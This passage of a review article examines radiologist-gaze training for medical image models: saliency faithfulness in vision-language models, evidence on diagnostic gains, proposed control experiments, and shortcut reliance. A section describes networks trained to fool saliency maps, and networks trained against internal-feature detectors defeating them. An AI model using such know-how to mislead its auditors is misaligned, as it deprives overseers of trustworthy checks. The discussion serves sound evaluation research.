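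| Model | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Occlusion effect in box | Attention in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 (−0.121 to −0.075) | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 (−0.071 to −0.030) | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 (−0.190 to −0.146) | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 (−0.130 to −0.104) | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 (+0.117 to +0.156) | 0.5% | 6.6% |

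For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, the patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. These correlations are far weaker than the −0.8 in the four-patch example, so the maps are close to useless as a guide to what the models use, even when read in reverse. Fine-tuning MedGemma on about 12,000 examples instead of 500 didn't change this.

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it hardly uses the image. In earlier work by Sadanandan and Behzadan, 99.1% of its answers were the same without the X-ray. Hiding a patch therefore barely changes its output, and the correlation compares its attention with tiny fluctuations in that output. A faithfulness score means little unless the model has been shown to need the image.

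Methods that take the model's answer into account did no better than raw attention, although the breast MRI study suggests that raw attention could be at a disadvantage because it isn't tied to a particular answer. Across the MedGemma versions, integrated gradients had correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 with the size of the occlusion effects, regardless of their direction, and attention multiplied by gradients had correlations of −0.19 to −0.26. Correlations for Winsor-CAM and RISE were close to zero.

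On VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were positive instead of negative, between +0.053 and +0.061. The safer conclusion is that attention and occlusion effects are nearly unrelated in these models, and that the sign of the correlation depends on the dataset. Replacing the grey squares with other fills didn't turn the negative correlation positive, so the grey fill is a less likely explanation. Patch size remains a concern because one square covers only a small part of an enlarged heart.

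A bigger gap is that Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report an occlusion correlation for the two classifiers. These controls show that the tests against expert marks can detect a map that points to the right place, but not what a faithful map would score on the occlusion test. In the paper's insertion and deletion tests, the DenseNet's Grad-CAM beat a random order by a statistically significant 0.024, while the VLMs differed from random by no more than 0.024 in either direction. These results support the contrast, but the control's small margin over random makes it a weak benchmark.

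CheXagent doesn't make the necessary attention weights available, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested its reliance directly. They hid either the area a radiologist had boxed or a random region of the same size, and compared the effects on the answer. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, with an interval that includes zero. On VinDr-CXR it was 0.568 when they filled the hidden regions with grey and 0.692 when they blurred them. The model detectably depended on the marked area only in VinDr-CXR, so a successful check at one hospital may not hold at another.

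Comparing attention with expert marks would have been misleading about several of these models. Of the five in the table, Qwen3-VL had the largest share of its attention inside the radiologists' boxes, yet those boxes accounted for only 3.1% of the occlusion effect. All three MedGemma versions depended on the boxes more than their attention suggested. An auditor checking whether a VLM relies on the places a radiologist looked at would do better to skip the attention map and compare the radiologist's gaze for a given finding with the occlusion effects, using more than one fill and more than one patch size.

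## Whether gaze training improves diagnosis

People can judge gaze training without saliency maps by testing whether it makes a model's diagnoses more accurate. Most developers who have tried gaze training report that it does. But the gains are usually small, and the models they compare usually differ in other ways too.

### What developers report

Riju and colleagues added the components of their training one at a time and tested each version of the model on 400 chest X-rays, with only the X-ray as input.

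| Training material | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, labels and boxes around anatomical regions | 0.821 | 0.579 |
| The same, plus the radiologists' dictation | 0.822 | 0.621 |
| The same, plus fixations as an extra input | 0.834 | 0.629 |
| The same, plus a penalty for mismatch with gaze | 0.857 | 0.656 |

According to the paper's abstract, adding "fixation supervision" raised AUC by 4.4% and F1 by 13.3%. Those are relative increases from the top row to the bottom row, so they include the effect of the dictation, which accounts for more than half of the rise in F1. Compared with the second row, gaze added 3.5 percentage points to each score.

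Even 3.5 points may overstate the effect of gaze. The paper describes the version with the penalty as a "high-capacity" configuration, so its network may also have been larger. The scores have no confidence intervals, and only 43 of the 400 test X-rays showed pneumonia. The paper's conclusion also gives different scores for what seems to be the same model (an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.62), and the discrepancy is about as large as the effect of gaze.

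The team then passed the classifier's findings to six language models, which wrote reports. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the F1 for correct findings rose from 0.045 without fixations to 0.528 with the full method. Four of the other models scored between 0.43 and 0.48 without fixations and rose to between 0.53 and 0.55. The sixth model's score fell from 0.394 to 0.213. A fault in that version of the pipeline probably caused Gemini's score of 0.045, because the other models scored much higher without fixations.

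In a larger test, Liu and colleagues pretrained CoGaze on about 240,000 chest X-rays, only 1,711 of which had gaze recordings, and then trained it to write reports. Software compared the findings in its reports with those in the radiologists' reports. The F1 score was 0.507 without the gaze penalty and 0.522 with it. Adding disease labels as a further training target raised it to 0.525. Removing the few lines on the patient's symptoms and history from this final version lowered the score to 0.499, so they seem to have mattered more than gaze.

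CoGaze's gaze penalty matches gaze to dictated sentences, so removing the penalty also removes the dictation. In the study by Riju and colleagues, dictation alone raised F1 by 4.2 points, so it could plausibly explain some or all of CoGaze's 1.5-point gain.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of gaze recordings while keeping the rest of the training the same.

| Gaze recordings | F1 |
|---|---|
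| 18 | 0.489 |
| 182 | 0.507 |
| 856 | 0.517 |
| 1,711 | 0.525 |

The steady rise is weaker evidence that gaze helps than it looks, because the full model needed several hundred recordings to beat the 0.507 scored by the simpler model, which used neither gaze nor disease labels. The series also omits the natural starting point, a model with the disease labels but no gaze. Each score appears to come from a single training run, and runs of the same model usually differ a little. The scores also depended on how the model used the gaze. With all the recordings, F1 was 0.503 with a penalty based on overlapping areas, 0.513 with squared error, and 0.525 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the team chose.

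CoGaze's largest advertised gain is a 23.2-point lead in AUC over the best rival system at recognising tuberculosis without any training on that task. The two systems differ in much more than their use of gaze. EGMA, another gaze-trained system, had an AUC of 0.404 on the same test, which is worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues had retrained EGMA from its published code using only X-rays with gaze recordings, so its low score may be due more to the small training set than to gaze.

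Some of these comparisons fit the argument that gaze helps most when labels are scarce. Liu and colleagues ran four systems themselves on X-rays of collapsed lungs. With 1% of the training labels, the two gaze-trained systems had F1 scores of 76.6% and 73.8%, while the other two had 57.8% and 53.1%. With all the labels, the four scored between 95.9% and 97.4%. The pattern didn't hold for pneumonia, where EGMA, one of the gaze-trained systems, came last of the four with 1% of the labels.

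*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* reports that GazeX, the vision-language model that learns the order in which radiologists inspect an image, achieved an F1 of 0.460 for findings in its reports and 65.1% accuracy in answering questions about X-rays. To test whether gaze contributed, the developers removed the model's three gaze tasks one at a time. Each removal lowered precision, recall and F1, and the complete model did significantly better than the reduced ones. However, a model that skips a task also gets less training, and each reduced model still had the other two gaze tasks. The result therefore shows that the tasks were worth adding, but not that they were better than the same amount of extra training without gaze.

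The developers also compared GazeX with Qwen2-VL, the general model they built it from, using the majority view of five radiologists as the correct answer. GazeX raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer findings than Qwen2-VL, and it correctly reported more findings than one of the radiologists. But the same five radiologists had supplied the gaze and dictation for its training, so GazeX may have learned what this group tends to mention. A fairer test would take the correct answers from radiologists whose data was not used to train the model.

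Cardiff University announced that its gaze-prediction model improved diagnostic performance "by up to 1.5%" when combined with other AI systems. The announcement doesn't specify which systems or whether the figure is in percentage points. The 1.5% was the best result, so the typical gain was presumably smaller.

### Why earlier studies disagree

The clearest example of contradictory results in the review by Neves and colleagues comes from three teams that used almost the same design on the EyeGaze recordings. Each team trained a network to diagnose chest X-rays and, as a second task, to predict the radiologist's gaze map.

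Karargyris and colleagues found no benefit from adding gaze-map prediction as a second task, and the review counts their result as a loss. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the second task made diagnosis worse and concluded that collecting gaze data wasn't worth the effort. Watanabe and colleagues then added a penalty for differences between gaze and the saliency map of the layers shared by both tasks, and diagnosis improved. Neves and colleagues suggest that without this penalty, the layers that produce the gaze map can learn their task while the shared layers hardly change.

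That explanation is sensible, and it is a reason to prefer methods that act directly on the features used for diagnosis. But all three teams relied on the same recordings of one radiologist. The review describes equivalent experiments in which the Karargyris and Agnihotri teams fed a sequence of gaze maps into the network. The two teams got different results, which the review attributes entirely to how they evaluated the models. If whether gaze seems to help can depend on the evaluation method, the effect is probably small compared with the noise in these tests.

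Other studies in the review reported more positive results. RadioTransformer, in which one network learns to predict gaze and is then used to train another, improved diagnosis on every dataset its developers tried.

Duan and colleagues couldn't combine the 41 studies they reviewed into an average effect, because the tasks, models, data and scores differed too much. Instead, they took one main result from each study, so their summary can't show how often a gain on one score came with a loss on another. In their discussion, they write that the evidence "consistently demonstrates" better diagnosis, but a paragraph later they describe it as "not uniformly positive". The second description is more accurate, because they also note that Karargyris and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues with their knee X-rays, found only limited improvements over strong baselines.

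### Eight readers and 80 X-rays

*GazeRIB* is a more systematic test than any of these, and it examines whose gaze a model should learn from. Five radiologists and three trainees each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months. Every usable reading became a training image, a copy of the X-ray with the unviewed areas blacked out. The models learned to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe).

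The researchers trained models under 13 conditions, which were no gaze, each reader's gaze alone, and the pooled gaze of each of four panels of readers. They repeated each condition with seven network architectures and ten random starting points, for a total of 910 models. To pool gaze, they put all the panel members' blacked-out copies into one training set rather than averaging their gaze maps.

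The main test used X-rays of 1,366 other patients at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The researchers scored it with macro F1, which gives each of the four grades equal weight. They then tested the same models, without retraining, on separating normal from abnormal X-rays in two outside collections, MIMIC-Eye and SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA. The second combines images from Spain with an international COVID-19 archive. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with models trained without gaze.

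| Whose gaze | Blacked-out images | Macro F1 at Emory (95% interval) | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | about 711 | +1.87 (−0.21 to 3.84) | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | 2,120 | +5.85 (3.11 to 8.45) | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Four radiologists, one trainee | 3,541 | +5.33 (2.67 to 7.96) | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.39 (2.27 to 8.21) | +1.96 | −0.95 |
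| All eight | 5,685 | +7.47 (4.60 to 10.16) | +4.24 | +0.75 |

At Emory, only the panels' gains in F1 were statistically significant, and the trainees' gaze was as useful as the radiologists'. All four panels also gained on SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, but none differed significantly from the baseline on MIMIC-Eye, where models trained on a single reader's gaze did worse. Choosing the best reader at Emory wouldn't have helped, because the radiologist whose gaze gave the largest gain there, 3.81 points, ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

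None of these models was close to clinical use. The average F1 was 31.2% without gaze and 38.6% with the gaze of all eight readers. The panels also brought the models' probabilities for "normal" and "abnormal" closer to the true rates, but the models' Brier scores, which measure the error in those probabilities, were between 0.085 and 0.087, and a model that gave every patient the same probability would score 0.087.

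The averages also hide large differences between architectures.

| Architecture | F1 without gaze | One reader | All eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 35.2% | 37.8% | 45.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 26.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.1% | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 32.5% | 33.8% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.4% | 34.2% | 42.1% |
| Swin Transformer | 38.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
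| Vision transformer | 24.5% | 17.4% | 17.1% |

The first five are CNNs, and using the gaze of all eight readers raised their F1 by an average of 11.9 points. The vision transformer got worse under every gaze condition. The Swin Transformer, the best model without gaze, scored about the same with it, but its results varied much more between runs. The researchers suggest that 80 source images are too few for transformers of this size.

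One reader's gaze raised the CNNs' F1 by 4.9 points on average, but the two transformers' F1 fell, which pulled the overall average gain down to 1.87 points. The conclusion that "one reader isn't enough" therefore depends partly on which networks the researchers included in the average.

The number of models can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. All 910 were trained on the same 80 patients, and the significance tests compare training runs, so they can't measure how much the result would change with other patients or readers. The study tested only one of the 56 possible groups of three from its eight readers, so the three trainees may have been a lucky choice.

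### Whether the gaze produced the gain

For the models without gaze, the researchers froze all the layers pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only a small classifier on top of them, using the 80 X-rays. For the gaze models, they first retrained the whole network on the blacked-out copies, then froze its layers and trained a new classifier on the original 80 X-rays.

So only the gaze models had a chance to adapt their visual features to X-rays, and this alone could explain the gain. *GazeRIB* acknowledges that its design can't separate the two effects. It defends the baseline by arguing that retraining a whole network on 80 images risks overfitting, where the network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. The worry is reasonable, but the gaze models faced the same risk, since their thousands of training images were copies of the same 80 X-rays. If the black areas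 protected them by making each copy different, randomly placed black areas might have done so too. Engineers often hide random parts of training images to reduce overfitting.

The vision transformer's decline fits this explanation, because retraining on so few patients could help a small CNN and harm a transformer, whichever areas the masks covered. The decline could also mean that transformers work poorly with gaze masks, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

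Adding readers also added training images, from about 711 for one reader to 5,685 for eight. The networks updated their weights after every 32 images, so one pass through the data meant about 22 updates for one reader and 178 for eight. The researchers argue that the number of images can't explain the whole pattern, because five radiologists supplied 68% more images than three trainees and produced a slightly smaller gain. But the two gains differ by only 0.46 points, and each has an interval more than five points wide.

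A simple calculation shows how well volume could explain the results. Going from one reader to eight multiplies the images by eight, which is three doublings, and raises the gain by 5.6 points, or about 1.87 per doubling. If every doubling were worth the same, the expected gain for a panel with $n$ images would be

$$\text{gain}(n)=1.87+1.87\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{n}{711}\right)$$

This gives 4.8 points for the three trainees and 6.2 for the five radiologists. The observed gains were 5.85 and 5.39, well within the uncertainty. The data are therefore compatible both with more images helping regardless of who read them and with a real benefit from combining different readers.

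Another reason for doubt is how much of the image the masks remove. In a reading without AI help, one reader's mask left about 21% of the image visible. The researchers write that masking "discards diagnostic signal" and ask how many readers are needed to stop losing it. If extra readers help by restoring what the masks removed, complete X-rays might work even better. The study neither retrained the whole network on complete X-rays nor tested random masks.

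Not all the gaze data came from ordinary reading, either. About 45% of the masks came from sessions in which an AI system's output, in some cases a Grad-CAM heatmap, appeared beside the X-ray. Masks from those sessions left only about 10% of the image visible. The researchers cropped the AI output from the training images, but it could still have influenced where people looked.

Training a model with human guidance can improve its performance for reasons unrelated to the guidance itself, as happened in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Some training methods push the model to rely on the regions that people consider relevant. These methods improved the answers, but Shrestha and colleagues found in 2020 that using irrelevant regions helped just as much, so the improvement evidently didn't come from teaching the models where to look.

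Gaze training in medicine may not work the same way. Lee and colleagues showed, by swapping recordings between patients, that gaze contains information about the individual patient. But it is uncertain whether networks learn from that information or benefit only from the extra training that comes with it.

The review by Duan and colleagues includes a stricter medical comparison, in which two networks learned to grade arthritis from altered copies of knee X-rays. One set of alterations preserved the areas where software predicted radiologists would look, and the other followed standard handmade rules. Accuracy was 58.8% with predicted gaze and 55.3% without it. Because both networks trained on altered images, the use of alterations alone can't explain the difference. But the joint is near the middle of almost every knee X-ray, so a rule that always preserved the middle might have done as well.

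### An experiment that would isolate the effect of gaze

Duan and colleagues ask researchers to run paired experiments, with and without gaze, on the same data and architecture. That would rule out many of the problems above, but removing gaze usually removes something else too, such as a penalty, a set of masks or a round of training. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving the comparison group a placebo. The equivalent here is to train the comparison model in the same way, but with false gaze maps.

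A study like *GazeRIB* could make the comparison in steps. Every condition except the existing baseline would retrain the whole network with the same number of images and updates, and every mask would hide the same share of the image.

| Images for retraining the whole network | What a gain over the previous row would suggest | Made-up F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the existing baseline) | | 31.0% |
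| Complete X-rays | Adapting the features to X-rays helps | 35.0% |
| X-rays with random masks | Hiding parts of the image helps | 36.0% |
| X-rays with average-gaze masks | Knowing where readers usually look helps | 37.0% |
| X-rays with masks from another patient with the same grade | Something about gaze for that grade helps | 37.5% |
| X-rays with masks from the patient's own readings | Gaze on this particular image helps | 38.5% |

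In the made-up results, the total gain is 7.5 points, about the same as the real gain for eight readers. Only one of those points comes from using gaze recorded for the right patient, and more than half of the gain comes from retraining the network. In real results, complete X-rays might beat every kind of mask, or gaze recorded for the right patient might account for most of the gain.

Masks can introduce a shortcut if the shape of the visible area is related to the grade. The condition with another patient's gaze tests for this. Swapping masks between patients with the same grade preserves that relationship but removes the information about where each patient's disease is. If swapped masks worked as well as the right ones, the network would probably be learning from the mask's shape or from general viewing habits.

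If training with an average gaze map worked as well as training with readers' gaze on each patient's X-ray, developers could record a few readers' eye movements once, make a single map and apply it to every X-ray. An outline of the lungs might work as well without any eye tracking, so it would be worth adding as another condition.

Giving each model 680 masks, either all from one reader or 85 from each of the eight, could separate the effect of the number of readers from that of the number of images. Repeating this with many different panels would show how much the results depend on who is in them. No new recordings would be needed, and each extra condition would require training 70 more models, a modest addition to the 910.

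For models that learn through a penalty, researchers can test whether the gaze itself helps by keeping the penalty but using gaze recorded on another patient's image. CoGaze would still receive every dictated sentence, but the gaze map for "opacity in the left lung" would come from another patient with the same finding. If the F1 stayed at 0.525, the gain more likely came from the dictation or the penalty itself than from the gaze. For GazeX, researchers could keep the three gaze tasks but use inspection paths from other patients' images.

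Researchers should repeat all of this at several outside hospitals, since *GazeRIB* found a clear benefit in one collection and none in another. They should also vary the number of labelled X-rays. The Emory team had labels for 2,897 X-rays besides the 80 with gaze, but used them only for choosing and testing models. A developer with that many labels would normally train on most of them, and the benefit of gaze might then shrink or disappear.

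The main alternative to recording radiologists' gaze is having them label more X-rays. The eight readers were scheduled to make 5,760 readings of 80 X-rays. This project reused recordings from an earlier study, but a hospital starting from scratch would have to choose between the two. Its radiologists could instead grade 5,760 different X-rays once each, and a fair trial of gaze training would include a model trained on those X-rays.

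## Whether a better match changes what the model relies on

Gaze training could be worthwhile even without a large gain in accuracy if it stopped models from using shortcuts. The usual evidence for this is a pair of saliency maps, one bright over a shoulder before training and the other bright over the lungs afterwards. The model may have stopped relying on the shoulder, or the map may have changed while the model still relies on it.

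### How a map can change on its own

Imagine a model whose score for pneumonia depends only on $t$, the brightness of a hospital's metal token. Suppose also that two neighbouring lung pixels, $a$ and $b$, are equally bright in every real X-ray. These two models then give every patient the same score:

$$s_1=5t\qquad\qquad s_2=5t+100\,(a-b)$$

The first model's gradient is 5 at the token and zero everywhere else. The second model's gradient is also 5 at the token, but it is 100 at one lung pixel and −100 at the other. A map of its gradient sizes would be twenty times brighter at those two pixels than at the token, and would match a radiologist's gaze much better than the first model's map. Yet the second model still relies on the token. Covering both lung pixels with the same grey leaves its score unchanged, while blacking out the token reduces it to zero.

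Real images contain many regularities like this one. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved how much these let a model's map change while its outputs on the data stay the same. If images with $D$ pixels vary in only $d$ independent ways, the data determine how a model's score changes in those $d$ directions and leave the other directions free. For any target map, there is a second model that gives the same output on all the data and has a map within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of the target, when both maps are scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. If X-rays with 224×224 (50,176) pixels varied in 500 independent ways, the error would be at most 0.01. The proof covers plain gradients and two related methods, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds such models.

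Grad-CAM leaves less freedom to change the map without changing the score. In many CNNs the average of the map's cells equals the score, apart from a constant, so a penalty can't change their total without changing the score too. It can still move values between cells. For example, a map with the values 6, 1, −2 and −1 gives the same score as one with 1, 6, −2 and −1. Since earlier layers mix information from a wide area into each cell, a network could move information about the token into a cell over the lung.

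### Moving the maps on purpose

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that this is easy to do in practice. They further trained three networks that already recognised everyday objects in photographs, using the squared-error penalty from gaze training but replacing the gaze map with a pattern they chose. The pattern was a frame around the edge of the picture, where there is usually nothing useful to see. In other versions, the penalty dimmed the map's originally brightest areas or moved its centre of mass away from its original position. The table shows the share of 10,000 new images on which each manipulation of Grad-CAM met the team's thresholds for success, followed by the network's accuracy.

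| Manipulation | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accuracy 72.4% | accuracy 76.1% | accuracy 74.4% |
| Map moved to the frame | 89.2%, accuracy 71.5% | 97.3%, accuracy 74.2% | 81.8%, accuracy 73.7% |
| Brightest areas dimmed | 96.0%, accuracy 72.1% | 99.9%, accuracy 74.7% | 98.3%, accuracy 73.1% |
| Centre of mass moved | 81.0%, accuracy 70.6% | 67.3%, accuracy 74.7% | 72.7%, accuracy 72.4% |

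No manipulation lowered accuracy by more than two points. The team also tried to swap the maps for two objects in the same picture, so that the evidence for "elephant" appeared on a fire engine. The swap worked on most images for ResNet-50 but almost never for DenseNet-121, so some maps are harder to produce than others.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the manipulation had changed what the networks used. They took a DenseNet-121 that they had manipulated to dim the brightest areas of its map, and removed parts of the images it was given. Removing the areas that were bright on the original map lowered the manipulated network's performance about as much as the original network's. Removing the areas that were bright on the new map lowered it less than removing areas at random. The manipulated network was still using much the same parts of the images, although its map now highlighted others.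 The team tested only one of the manipulated networks this way.

Radiologists look at places that often contain evidence, so a network might satisfy a gaze penalty by learning to use that evidence. It could hardly satisfy the frame penalty this way, because a frame contains almost no evidence. However, the gaze penalty depends only on the map, and the diagnostic loss gives the network no reason to drop a shortcut that predicts the label. Heo and colleagues showed that training can change the map without changing what the model relies on, and with little loss of accuracy, but they did not show how often this happens in gaze-trained models.

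That is enough to weaken a match as evidence, since developers might be able to train almost any model to produce one. Switching to another saliency method doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Heo and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to move its Grad-CAM maps to the frame, its layer-wise relevance propagation maps moved on only 0.8% of images, so an auditor who compared the two would have noticed the mismatch. But the same training on DenseNet-121 also moved the gradient maps, on 92.1% of images. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in detectors that read a network's internal features. After a network was trained against such a detector, the detector sometimes stopped working, although a newly fitted one could usually still find the feature.

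### X-rays with a shortcut built in

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested the link between saliency maps and shortcuts on medical images. They expected models that performed well on new data to have saliency maps that highlighted the correct anatomy. They built a shortcut into the training data and reversed it in the test data.

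In their pneumonia task, the shortcut was the view, which is whether the X-ray beam crossed the chest from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were imaged in one view and 90% of those without it in the other. The test set reversed this pattern, so the AUC directly measured shortcut use. A network that used only the view would rank a sick patient above a healthy one in 1% of pairs and tie them in 18%, for an AUC of 0.01 + 0.18/2 = 0.10. A network trained without the shortcut scored 0.76.

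Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia, and the team tried five ways of using them:

- **Masked** training scrambles the pixels outside the boxes. It resembles the masking in *GazeRIB*.
- **ActDiff** trains the network to compute the same internal features from the full image as from a scrambled copy.
- **Adversarial** training adds a second network that tries to tell from those features whether the image was scrambled, and trains the first network to prevent it.
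- **RRR** is the penalty that Ross and colleagues proposed on gradients outside the marked region.
- **GradMask** is a similar penalty, applied to the gradient of the difference between the scores for "sick" and "healthy".

The next table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the IoU between the experts' boxes and the brightest part of the saliency map, where that part is chosen to be the same size as the boxes.

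| Training | AUC, view reversed | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, occlusion | AUC, no shortcut in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

ActDiff reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut the most, yet its overlap with the boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best or joint-best overlap on every saliency method tested, including plain gradients (0.17, against 0.10 for ordinary training). Its AUC only reached chance, up from 0.20, so GradMask probably reduced the network's use of the view without teaching it to recognise pneumonia reliably.

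All the overlaps were very low, which limits what we can conclude from them. If a box covers a tenth of the X-ray, an area of the same size placed at random would overlap it by about 0.05. Most of these maps were therefore no better than a random guess at where the pneumonia was, and the difference between 0.05 and 0.02 may mean little. Still, someone choosing between these networks by their maps would have passed over the one that depended least on the shortcut.

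The second X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart, with the hospital as the shortcut. Instead of expert boxes, it used a circle that excluded the edges of the image. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 without the shortcut. ActDiff raised the overlap with the circle from 0.33 to 0.58 but the AUC only to 0.73. Masked training gave the highest AUC, 0.77, with an overlap of 0.38. Overlap and AUC did improve together for ActDiff and GradMask, but the gains in AUC were small compared with the variation between runs, and no method came close to 0.93.

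### Why the synthetic images behaved differently

Viviano and colleagues also made a synthetic dataset in which the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In training, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. The test images reversed this. An ordinary network learned the position of the box and got an AUC of zero. Methods that directed the network to the crosses improved both the AUC and the overlap, and across all the training runs the two rose together.

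In these images, the shortcut and the real evidence are in different places, and the marked regions contain nothing misleading. A network that stops using the corner has to use the crosses, so its map moves to them. In X-rays, however, the average images for the two views differ over the lungs, shoulders and torso, so a network can recognise the view from inside an expert's box as well as from outside it. Moving its map into the box therefore doesn't force it to stop using the view as a shortcut.

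Viviano and colleagues suggest another reason. A filter that learns to detect a pattern inside the box will also respond to similar patterns elsewhere, and nothing stops the network from using those patterns when it sees the full image. A network could then depend on a sound feature while its map highlights the wrong places. Even on the synthetic images, the network trained with masks solved the task without ever seeing the corner box in training, but its maps still highlighted the corner.

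### The reply from advocates of gaze training

Several of these methods reduced the use of shortcuts, as they were meant to. In the pneumonia task, ActDiff recovered most of the performance lost to the shortcut. Advocates can argue that if using expert regions achieves this, it hardly matters that the maps look wrong.

This is a fair reply, and it may be the best argument for guiding models with expert regions. But ActDiff can hurt performance when there is no shortcut to remove. On pneumonia data without a shortcut, it lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, and masked training lowered it to chance.

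The gains also depended on how the methods were tuned. Developers normally choose settings, such as the strength of a penalty, using validation images that resemble the training images. Viviano and colleagues used validation images with the shortcut reversed, which favored settings that suppressed it. When they used validation images with the same shortcut as the training images and fixed the penalty strength in advance, the benefit on pneumonia largely disappeared. ActDiff then had an AUC of 0.33 and masked training 0.43, against 0.37 for ordinary training. Masked training still helped on the enlarged-heart task, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.64. Viviano and colleagues recommend drawing validation images from a different setting, where the shortcut is unlikely to hold, even if nobody knows what the shortcut is.

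A developer who knows the shortcut can penalise a model directly for using it, without marking any region of the image. Fel and colleagues did this for collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest drain that is easy to see on an X-ray. In their training set, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They took the average difference between a network's internal features for X-rays with and without a drain, and penalised the network when its diagnosis responded to changes in that direction.

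The measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups of patients: those with or without the disease, and with or without a drain. Ordinary training scored 33.3%, and training on data in which drains didn't predict the disease scored 56.0%. The penalties closed most of that gap. The evidence is limited because each group had only 25 test patients, and even 56.0% is poor. In another version, an AI agent picked out suspicious features without drain labels, and some of the resulting models matched or beat 56.0%. But the team still used drain labels to choose the settings, so this approach also needed validation data that could reveal the shortcut.

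### Brain tumours, and results that point the other way

Akter and colleagues examined what a better map means when training never specifies where the model should look. They used 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. Their training method rewarded a network when flipping a scan flipped its Grad-CAM map in the same way. They used tumour outlines only to check the maps, not to train the network.

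| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's brightness inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one didn't change. The insertion score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 for gliomas but fell from 0.96 to 0.90 for meningiomas. The team trained each network with only one random seed, and the overall scores differed by no more than they typically varied between the five patient groups they tested on.

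These scores measure how well each map describes its own network, but they don't directly compare what the two networks rely on. If both maps were very faithful, a shift towards the tumour would mean that the second network used the tumour more. A simpler test would be to hide the tumour from both networks and compare how much their scores fell. This matters particularly here because earlier research found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the scan. Both networks were right about pituitary tumours more than 94% of the time, even though the brightest point of the map was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases.

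Training on an attention map doesn't always make the map less faithful. *CAMAL* (2026) trained models' attention to follow outlines of the relevant objects, and found that the maps became both better aligned and more faithful. Task performance improved less, and less consistently.

In *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (2026), similar training concentrated a transformer's attention near the lining of the lung. The F1 score improved in all five splits of the data, but the gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.0625). That is the lowest value the two-sided test can give with five splits, so the result is more promising than it sounds. When the researchers guided all six of the network's attention units instead of only some, performance fell. They suggest that the network could no longer pick up useful signs elsewhere.

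Performance can also improve without a better match. Sharma and colleagues trained two copies of a vision-language model on radiologists' spoken reasoning, and gave one copy their cursor traces as well. On 600 X-rays from two outside collections, the traces raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.7%, but the average correlation between the model's Grad-CAM maps and the experts' traces fell from 0.083 to −0.004. Most of the accuracy gain came from fewer false alarms on normal X-rays in one collection.

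They then blacked out the part of the X-ray where each finding was. The model trained with traces still reported the finding in 4% of cases, and the model trained without them in 6%, a difference that could easily be chance. So the traces improved the answers, but neither the maps nor the occlusion test shows that they changed where the model got its evidence. The occlusion result also calls for some caution, because both models reported disease every time they were given no image.

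None of these studies used recorded gaze. Viviano and colleagues used boxes and circles, and Akter and colleagues didn't give the network any expert-marked regions. A gaze map is a looser guide than a box, so gaze training might do less to remove shortcuts than masks did, but it might also do less damage when there is no shortcut.

### Tests that would show a change in reliance

The most direct method is to run the same occlusion test before and after gaze training. In this made-up example, both trained models have the same improved map.

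| Model | Map's brightness over the opacity | Fall in score, opacity hidden | Fall in score, token hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaze training | 20% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| After, only the map changed | 80% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| After, reliance changed | 80% | 0.50 | 0.05 |

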